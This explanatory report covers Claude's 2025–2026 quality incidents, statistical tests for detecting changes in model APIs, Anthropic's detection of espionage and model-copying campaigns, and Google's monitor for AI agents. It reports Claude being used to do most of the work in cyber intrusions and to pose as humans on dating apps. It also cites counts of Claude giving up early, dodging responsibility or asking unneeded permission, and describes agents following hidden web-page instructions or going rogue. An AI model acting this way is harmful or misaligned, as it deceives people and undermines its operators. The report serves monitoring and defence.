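The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's processors. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic identified it and rolled the change back. In an earlier notice, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic had reported 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 after an update to the software that runs the model. The dates suggest this was the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 users kept getting corrupted answers for five days after Anthropic withdrew the update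 from Opus 4.1.

The third fault was in how Claude picks its next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software chooses one at random after discarding the least likely. On Google's processors, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit format holds only two or three significant digits, so 0.4001 and 0.4005 become the same number. Steps using different formats could then rank different tokens first, and the software sometimes discarded the most probable token.

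Anthropic had noticed one form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 (it gives both the 25th and the 26th), it replaced the workaround with a proper fix, which exposed another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and in some configurations this method returned completely wrong results. Even switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Engineers first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back there on 4 September. After user reports, they did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too as a precaution. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one. Anthropic does not give the share of requests affected by the second and third faults.

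### Why diagnosis took weeks

The routing error lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed the fix. The company's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial release to a small group all failed to reveal the decline that users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If an agent makes an error in its code and then corrects it, a benchmark that grades only the finished program records a success. Anthropic also admits relying too much on noisy evaluations. It did not run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and a benchmark run directly on a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing error, however many questions it contains.

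The complaints were hard to interpret. Some users are always dissatisfied, so the first reports looked like normal variation. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and many customers noticed no problem. Routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few people had a much worse experience than others. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

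Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect customers, but they kept engineers from examining the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults.

### How many answers it takes

Even a perfect grader needs a large sample to notice a small fault. Suppose 2% of Claude's answers normally fail, and a fault ruins another 0.8%. To compare a group of answers from before the change with an equally large group from after it, the number needed in each is approximately

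n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real change of this size four times in five. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.028, n is about 5,700. If the fault ruins 16% of answers, p₂ is 0.18 and n is about 50.

These figures use the shares of requests sent to the wrong server, taken from Anthropic's postmortem. Some of those requests may not have produced a bad answer, and the table shows how much this matters.

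| Requests sent to the wrong server | Share of these with a ruined answer | Overall failure rate | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All | 2.8% | 5,700 |
| 0.8% | A quarter | 2.2% | 81,000 |
| 16% | All | 18% | 50 |
| 16% | A quarter | 6% | 370 |

A company that graded 1,000 answers a day would need nearly six days to collect 5,700, and just over an hour to collect 50. It would also have to collect and grade answers separately for each model and platform, since the faults differed between them. On Amazon's service, even at the peak of 0.18%, the company would need about 99,000 answers per group.

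Sticky routing violates the formula's assumption that the answers are independent. Suppose the company collects its 5,700 answers in 57 conversations of 100 answers each, and every conversation stays on one server. If 0.8% of conversations go to the wrong server, there is a 63% chance that none of these 57 will. Testers should therefore start a new conversation for each question.

### What Anthropic changed

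Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its software, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Because these use the company's own questions, engineers can read the answers without intruding on customers' privacy. Before each deployment, Anthropic now also tests for unexpected characters. This is a form of signature detection, and it should catch a repeat of the second fault but not the first.

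Anthropic still wants users to report bad answers, and has promised tools for investigating their reports without weakening privacy. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

### The same problem in 2026

Users again noticed first when Claude Code got worse the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, describes three product changes. The models and the API were working normally.

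- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Its own tests had shown only a slight loss of quality. It reversed the decision on 7 April, after users objected.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion happen on every later turn as well, so Claude forgot why it had done things and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
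- On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. This made its code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The first change was a deliberate compromise that Anthropic explained to users at the time, while the other two were mistakes that its tests had missed. Human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the deletion bug, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. Weeks of testing found no problem with the word limits, until Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop in one of them. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks, the formula above gives a required sample size of about 2,900 tasks per version.

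The continuous tests Anthropic promised in 2025 targeted server faults, so they could easily miss a bad instruction in one product. After the second episode, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version.

According to TechRadar, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed over 6,800 coding sessions. Cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Logs from one company's engineers provide a narrower baseline than complaints from the whole public, though a change in the engineers' work could also affect the count.

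Such a log shows when behaviour changed but not why. Replying to the analysis, a member of the Claude Code team posting as bcherny said that one change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. Many customers remained suspicious. Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints, and that even after the April explanation one user doubted that the company had fixed all the problems.

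### Testing a model from outside

Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers cannot inspect its servers to check this, but they can test whether the answers have changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to an API and to a reference, then compares the two sets of answers. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date.

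The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that Kore and colleagues used on X-rays. Here the kernel, or similarity score, is the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the reference answers a question about Paris with "Paris is very large" and "Paris is quite large", and the API answers "Paris has many people" and "Paris has many museums". Counting each word as a token, the two reference answers match in three positions, and so do the two API answers. Any reference answer matches any API answer only in the first position. The discrepancy is therefore

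3 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 4

The auditor can check whether 4 is large with a permutation test, as Badea and colleagues did with X-rays. The other two ways to split the four answers into pairs both give 1 + 1 − 2 × 2 = −2, so the real split has the largest value. But it would be the largest of three by chance one time in three, so the test needs many more answers. An auditor who has the reference model can instead draw fresh pairs of samples from it, as Gao and colleagues did in their main experiments.

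The test used 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers to each. The altered models were either watermarked, so that their text carried a hidden statistical mark, or quantised, with weights stored at lower precision to save money. The test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level, but was much weaker against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It easily detected a swap to an entirely different model, except between some members of Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

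In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) from nine companies, all offering Llama models, at a cost of no more than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights, even though the test accepted both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as genuine. Perplexity's endpoints all failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Every Together AI endpoint passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

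These results are more than two years old and may be of little use for judging the same companies today. They also don't show that the eleven endpoints were worse, because on a coding test the discrepancy between two endpoints was only moderately correlated with the difference in their accuracy.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

A single audit costs little, but repeating it every hour adds up. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, put the cost of hourly model equality testing at $146 a year for one model, at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Their own method costs 14 cents. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some APIs return on request. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over several requests.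 The test statistic is

S = mean over tokens i of |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i before and after. If one token's average moves from −0.5 to −0.7 and another's from −2.0 to −1.6, S is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. On a set of small, deliberate changes to open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

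The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Testing each one hourly at the 5% level would give about 227 false alarms a day, so the researchers set a far stricter threshold, requiring S to exceed 1 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Nobody outside the companies could confirm the changes. Of the four providers the team contacted, two did not reply and two would not share details.

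Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. The test searches for "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable. At temperature 0, a model is set to choose its most probable token, but rounding and other small irregularities can make it answer such a prompt "yes" half the time and "no" the other half. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

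The test sends each of five such prompts three times. When two answers are exactly tied, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times for one prompt a quarter of the time, and for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the method had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for model equality testing at the same cost. At least one border input was found on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

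In an earlier trial, the team followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. This confirmation is better evidence than the 37 suspected changes, but it covers only one case.

### Providers who mix models or recognise the test

A dishonest provider could identify an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model. A prompt containing only the letter "x" is easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that instead uses queries with no recognisable pattern to compare an API with a local copy of the genuine model.

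A provider could also send only a fraction of all requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest providers differ too, for example in their temperature settings or hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) separates the two on the assumption that an honest setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few that remain odd. The auditor runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and computes

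z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so it is higher for less expected tokens. If an answer's total surprisal is 40, the expected total is 25 and the standard deviation is 4, its z-score is 3.75. The method first adjusts its assumed temperature until the z-scores are centred on zero, which removes most of the shift caused by legitimate settings. It then counts the answers with z-scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

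With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The other three settings all involved an earlier release of the same model, and in one of them the method never detected the substitution. Adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based test never detected 10% substitution by the main substitutes when their thresholds allowed for the same variation among honest endpoints.

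Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, makes the same point about model equality testing. The study used this method to show that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave different answers from the official version.

Claude's customers have fewer options, because *API-TAIL* and the rank-based test need a copy of the genuine model and Anthropic does not publish its weights. They can compare the API's current answers with earlier ones, but a small routing error would be easy to miss. A border-input check uses only 15 answers, and with 0.8% of requests going to the wrong server, there is an 89% chance that all 15 would come from the right one. No test of the API could have caught the Claude Code faults of 2026. Customers would have had to test Claude Code itself, including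 sessions left idle for more than an hour.

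## Espionage and model copying among Claude's customers

A model that works as its developer intended can still do harm, depending on who uses it and for what, so the developer has to look for anomalies among its customers. Single messages often reveal little. For example, a request to scan a network for weaknesses may come from a hired security tester or from an intruder. Anthropic has disclosed two kinds of campaign, espionage and model copying, that it found by looking across many requests and accounts.

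### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to break into networks and steal data. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Unlike in intrusions by an AI developer's own agents, human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

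Each task looked legitimate on its own, but Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any human could type. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error the next day.) The group also sent Claude far more data than it got back as text, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

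A high request rate is weak evidence by itself, because any company that leaves coding agents running overnight can produce one. It becomes much more suspicious if the requests also probe the networks of many unrelated organisations.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not publish how it linked the accounts to one another. Detection came too late to stop some of the intrusions. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

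Outside researchers criticised how little evidence Anthropic released. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected to the lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often the humans had to step in and which tasks AI had really made faster.

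Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. He blamed China partly because the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He also cited the group's schedule, which was mostly nine to six with weekends off and an apparent break for a Chinese holiday, though working hours are easy to fake. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and suspected that the group wanted to be seen. China's Foreign Ministry said China does not support hacking.

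### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. About 24,000 accounts took part, with an average of roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach through legitimate use.

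The accounts stood out as a group. Those Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. In Anthropic's example of a repeated prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The request is unremarkable on its own, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

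Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies using network addresses, infrastructure and metadata (technical details that accompany a request). Some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's campaign was consistent with its published product plans, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

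Shared timing and payments are good evidence that accounts are connected, but they do not identify who runs them. Anthropic's attribution depends on metadata it has not released, although it says other companies confirmed some of its findings. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and used the disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The three companies do not appear to have replied publicly.

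### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic has not said whether its Clio system helped to find either campaign, but Clio is the best-documented tool for finding patterns of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that turns a large sample of conversations into a map of what people use Claude for:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. It leaves out private details. Software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
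2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters.
4. Claude reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
5. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information.
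6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, and analysts explore it on a map. They can colour the map by growth rate or by how often Claude refused, for example.

The k-means algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns every item to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its items and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose four conversations have the one-number embeddings 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the centres start at 1 and 2. The first groups are {1} and {2, 9, 10}, so the centres move to 1 and 7. The 2 is now closer to the first centre, so the groups become {1, 2} and {9, 10} and don't change again.

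Clio correctly categorized 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects were known, compared with 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio groups conversations into clusters, and analysts decide which ones look wrong. It has no anomaly score or threshold. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, Anthropic skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. One such run found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Other runs led Anthropic to remove unauthorised resellers and a network that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play.

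### What a single message cannot show

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 200 of them, from 200 accounts, normally open with something like the data-analyst prompt. A copying campaign adds 10,000 more from 500 accounts, only 20 per account, so no account looks unusually busy. Any classifier that reads one message at a time must give identical messages identical scores, so its AUROC for distinguishing the campaign from honest users is exactly 0.5.

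The daily count in the cluster rises from 200 to 10,200. If the count normally varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be √200, or about 14, and the increase would be about 700 times that. Real counts vary far more, such as when a popular video recommends a prompt, but a cluster that grows to 51 times its usual size is still worth investigating. Because Clio compares meanings, it can also group requests that are worded differently and that a search for repeated text would miss.

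Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps and told users that everyone on the apps was human. In two weeks the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The harm was not visible in any message, because each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and the deception lay in what the studio had told its users.

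Classifiers can stop a single dangerous request as it arrives, whereas Clio finds only patterns that many conversations share. Clio's k-means algorithm puts every conversation in some cluster, so a single case of extreme misuse can go unnoticed in a cluster of harmless ones.

Anthropic also uses Clio to check its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the team found likely mistakes where they disagreed. The classifiers had flagged advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The ratings used to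 judge the classifiers also came from a model and may share some of their errors.

### Two hundred students with the same prompt

A university class is a hard test for any method of detecting coordination. Suppose a lecturer gives 200 students the data-analyst prompt to paste into Claude, and most of them do the assignment the evening before it is due.

| Signal | The class | A copying campaign |
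|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nearly identical | Nearly identical |
| Timing | Concentrated before the deadline | Coordinated |
| Network | One campus | Shared addresses or infrastructure |
| Payment | Shared if the university pays | Sometimes shared |
| Total volume | 3,000 exchanges at 15 per student | 150,000 to 13 million in the February cases |
| Other use of the accounts | Essays, other courses, personal questions | Mostly the same few abilities |
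| After the deadline | Stops | Continues |

The first four signals do not separate the two groups. Counting flags per account does not help either, because all 200 students would collect them for the same reason. Volume separates the groups better, but the first 3,000 exchanges of a campaign may look just like the class's, and waiting for a difference to appear gives the copier more time.

Legitimate groups are probably also much more common than campaigns. Suppose an operator sees five campaigns a month and 1,000 legitimate groups, such as classes, staff training and users of popular prompt templates. A rule based on the first three signals catches all five campaigns but also flags 30% of the legitimate groups, or 300. Its precision is therefore 5 / 305, or 1.6%, and with 200 accounts in each group, automatic bans would hit 60,000 innocent accounts. If checks on volume and other use lowered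 the false positive rate to 0.5% without missing a campaign, precision would rise to 50%, but automatic bans would still hit 1,000 innocent accounts.

In 2024, Anthropic took no automatic action based on Clio clusters alone. A few authorised staff reviewed suspicious clusters and could read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. In the case of the class, a reviewer who read the conversations would soon come across the assignment, but one who relied on the cluster's title might be misled. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that these descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm. If Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where none exists.

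After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts because fraudsters had often exploited them, so students may face extra checks. It also tightened verification for security research programmes and start-ups.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

People whose accounts Anthropic has banned can appeal. The figures for 2025 come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026), and cover bans for every kind of violation.

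| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 690,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% |

The last row doesn't measure the share of bans that were wrong, because most people never appealed. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent user may also give up or open another account. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, the second half of 2025 would have had about 47,000 wrongful bans, not 1,700. The true number could be lower, because fraudsters are probably less likely to appeal, or higher, because reviewers can reject valid appeals. Anthropic could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans.

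The totals also do not show how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes both proactive detection and user reports. User reports are unlikely to expose espionage or copying, since the only users who see the conversations are the ones responsible.

### From banning accounts to identifying organisations

The copying continued after February. By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and it gave the number of exchanges for five of them.

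| Company | February 2026 disclosure | September 2026 disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |

The increase may reflect more copying, better detection or both. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic soon moved to another.

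Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a network and act against all its accounts together. If it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. It also runs classifiers built to recognise copying, and has changed what Claude reveals of its reasoning so that stolen answers are less useful for training even if detection fails. OpenAI has also warned of distillation since early 2025, and Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026.

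AI now lets a lone criminal run operations that once needed a skilled team, so Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable clue to who is responsible. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones mainly in how they orchestrated the work, not in technical skill. Anthropic's September disclosure includes indicators of compromise for some operations. Critics had said these were missing in the GTG-1002 case.

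Account checks are replacing some judgements about content, for example in biology. Several researchers used Claude to study toxins that could lead to new painkillers or to weapons, and the classifiers let most of this work through by design. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably infer a user's intentions in such technical work, and that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

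### The cost to privacy

To get better evidence about accounts, Anthropic has to learn more about the people who use them. For research with Clio, it promises that its staff have no access to raw conversations and that it never analyses any individual's behaviour. Its safety investigations, however, do examine individuals. In February, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and its September disclosure describes what particular users were working on.

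Some of those users had not chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, and that Xiaomi replayed its customers' conversations through Claude to produce training data. The forwarded material included working passwords, company documents and footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic blames the companies for exposing this data, but its own investigation also exposed it to more people.

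Aggregated results carry a smaller risk, but it has grown as more people see them. In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which outside groups used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. The groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), received cluster summaries and counts, which Anthropic also published. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

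*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) was less reassuring, finding that an attacker could extract private information from Clio's summaries. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and ran it on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. An attacker who could add conversations to the data, and who knew a person's age, sex and one symptom, recovered the person's disease from the summaries in up to 65% of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right. The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. The test did not use the live system or any real patient's data.

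Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and is exploring better filters and tighter access. In its appendix, it judges this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, because an outsider would not know when a study was sampling conversations or what question it was meant to answer, and staff review every summary before release. The Imperial audit therefore assumed an attacker who works only from published data. Annamalai and colleagues object that wider access brings in people who know a study's design, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

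They also doubt that more filters will be enough without a formal guarantee, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's conversation can affect the output. Tamkin and colleagues had thought such guarantees were hard to apply to summaries written in ordinary language, but Annamalai and colleagues point to another system, URANIA, that provides them.

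## Watching AI agents at work: Google's two-stage detector

A business that uses AI agents has to monitor the agents as well as their users. An agent may follow an instruction hidden in a web page, repeat a failed step for hours, or comply with a user's excessive request. In September 2026, Google previewed Agent Anomaly Detection, a service that looks for such behaviour in agents running on its cloud platform.

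### What the detector reads

The service works from logs and traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording what software does. A trace lists the steps of a session, including each tool call and its parameters. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the records must also contain the text of users' prompts and the agent's responses. The analysis has three layers:

1. Fast statistical and machine learning models scan the sessions and pick out the outliers.
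2. A language model reads the flagged sessions, gives a verdict on each and explains it in plain language.
3. If a case needs a closer look, the service examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

The third layer refines the second, so the main division is between a low-compute scan of everything and a compute-intensive reading of a few sessions.

The built-in detectors cover four risks from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security: misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, failures that spread or repeat in loops, and "rogue" agents that abandon their assigned role. A fifth category, resource exhaustion, covers excessive use of computing power, tokens or network capacity. Because Google chose these categories in advance, the language model's stage is partly signature detection, even though the first scan can pick out anything unusual. Infosecurity Magazine's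 *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes a companion service that looks only for known signs of attack, such as connections to known bad addresses.

The detector covers only agents that run on Google's Agent Runtime, use the Python version of its development kit and keep their logs in the United States. Other agents don't appear in its list of agents to monitor. This is a large gap for many companies. Nudge Security found agents on 15 platforms among its customers, and more than half of the organisations with agents had them on at least two, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026).

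### An agent that copies a catalogue

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool called list_inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting from a different place in the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. There may be no errors, and no call breaks an explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic scraping, or copying data in bulk.

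The service issues a finding of "resource exhaustion", with critical severity and a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool, requiring authorisation for bulk requests, and setting an alert for similar patterns. The finding goes to Security Command Center, where a company's security staff see it with their other alerts.

The category describes the load on the system, but the loss of data may matter more, so an analyst has to read the explanation as well as the label. The agent also did what the user wanted. The underlying fault is that the tool lets any user list everything, and only the authorisation check would fix that.

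The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it does not slow the agent down, but it also cannot stop the step it is examining. A customer can program the agent to block later tool calls when a finding exceeds a chosen severity and probability, although the agent may already have copied most of the catalogue by then.

### How a cheap first pass can work

Google's documentation does not name the algorithm behind the first layer. An isolation forest can illustrate a scan of this kind, though Google may use something quite different. The algorithm picks one feature at random, such as the number of tool calls, and cuts the sessions into two groups at a random point between the feature's lowest and highest values. It repeats this within each group until every session is alone. The result is one tree, and a forest contains many. Unusual sessions tend to end up alone after only a few cuts. The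 anomaly score of session x is

s(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c(n)), with c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the session, n is the number of sessions in each tree, and c(n) is the average number of cuts expected in a random tree of that size. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly, and scores below 0.5 indicate an ordinary session.

Suppose an inventory agent has six sessions in a day:

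| Session | Tool calls | Items returned | Average cuts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price check | 2 | 20 | 2.98 | 0.49 |
| Stock query | 3 | 30 | 3.66 | 0.42 |
| Comparison of two brands | 4 | 40 | 3.66 | 0.42 |
| Reorder list | 5 | 50 | 3.00 | 0.49 |
| Customer copies the catalogue | 100 | 10,000 | 2.02 | 0.62 |
| Annual stocktake, including discontinued items | 120 | 12,000 | 1.84 | 0.64 |

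For six sessions, c(n) is 2.9. About 82% of first cuts fall in the wide gap between the four small sessions and the two large ones, and one more cut then separates the large ones. A threshold of 0.6 flags both, and the harmless stocktake has the higher score. A second stage that reads the prompts is useful because an analyst might be able to tell from them which of the two is legitimate, which is impossible from the numbers alone.

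Each of the two large sessions also makes the other look somewhat less unusual. Without the stocktake, the copying session would score 0.76. If hundreds of users copied the catalogue on the same day, their sessions would form a dense group and might no longer look unusual. Building each tree from a small random sample of sessions reduces this problem.

The two stages together can be much more precise than the first alone. Suppose an operator has 100,000 sessions a day, ten of them harmful. The first stage catches eight of these and also flags 1% of the harmless sessions, or about 1,000, so its precision is 0.8%. The language model then reads only the flagged sessions, about 1% of the traffic. If it confirms 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones, the analyst gets about 7 true alerts and 50 false ones, a precision of about 13%.

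That 5% may be optimistic, because the harmless sessions that reach the language model are the strangest ones. The language model also never reads the two harmful sessions that the first pass missed, so even a better model could not catch them. They probably look statistically normal, as when an agent sends a single password to an outside address.

### Why employee baselines transfer poorly

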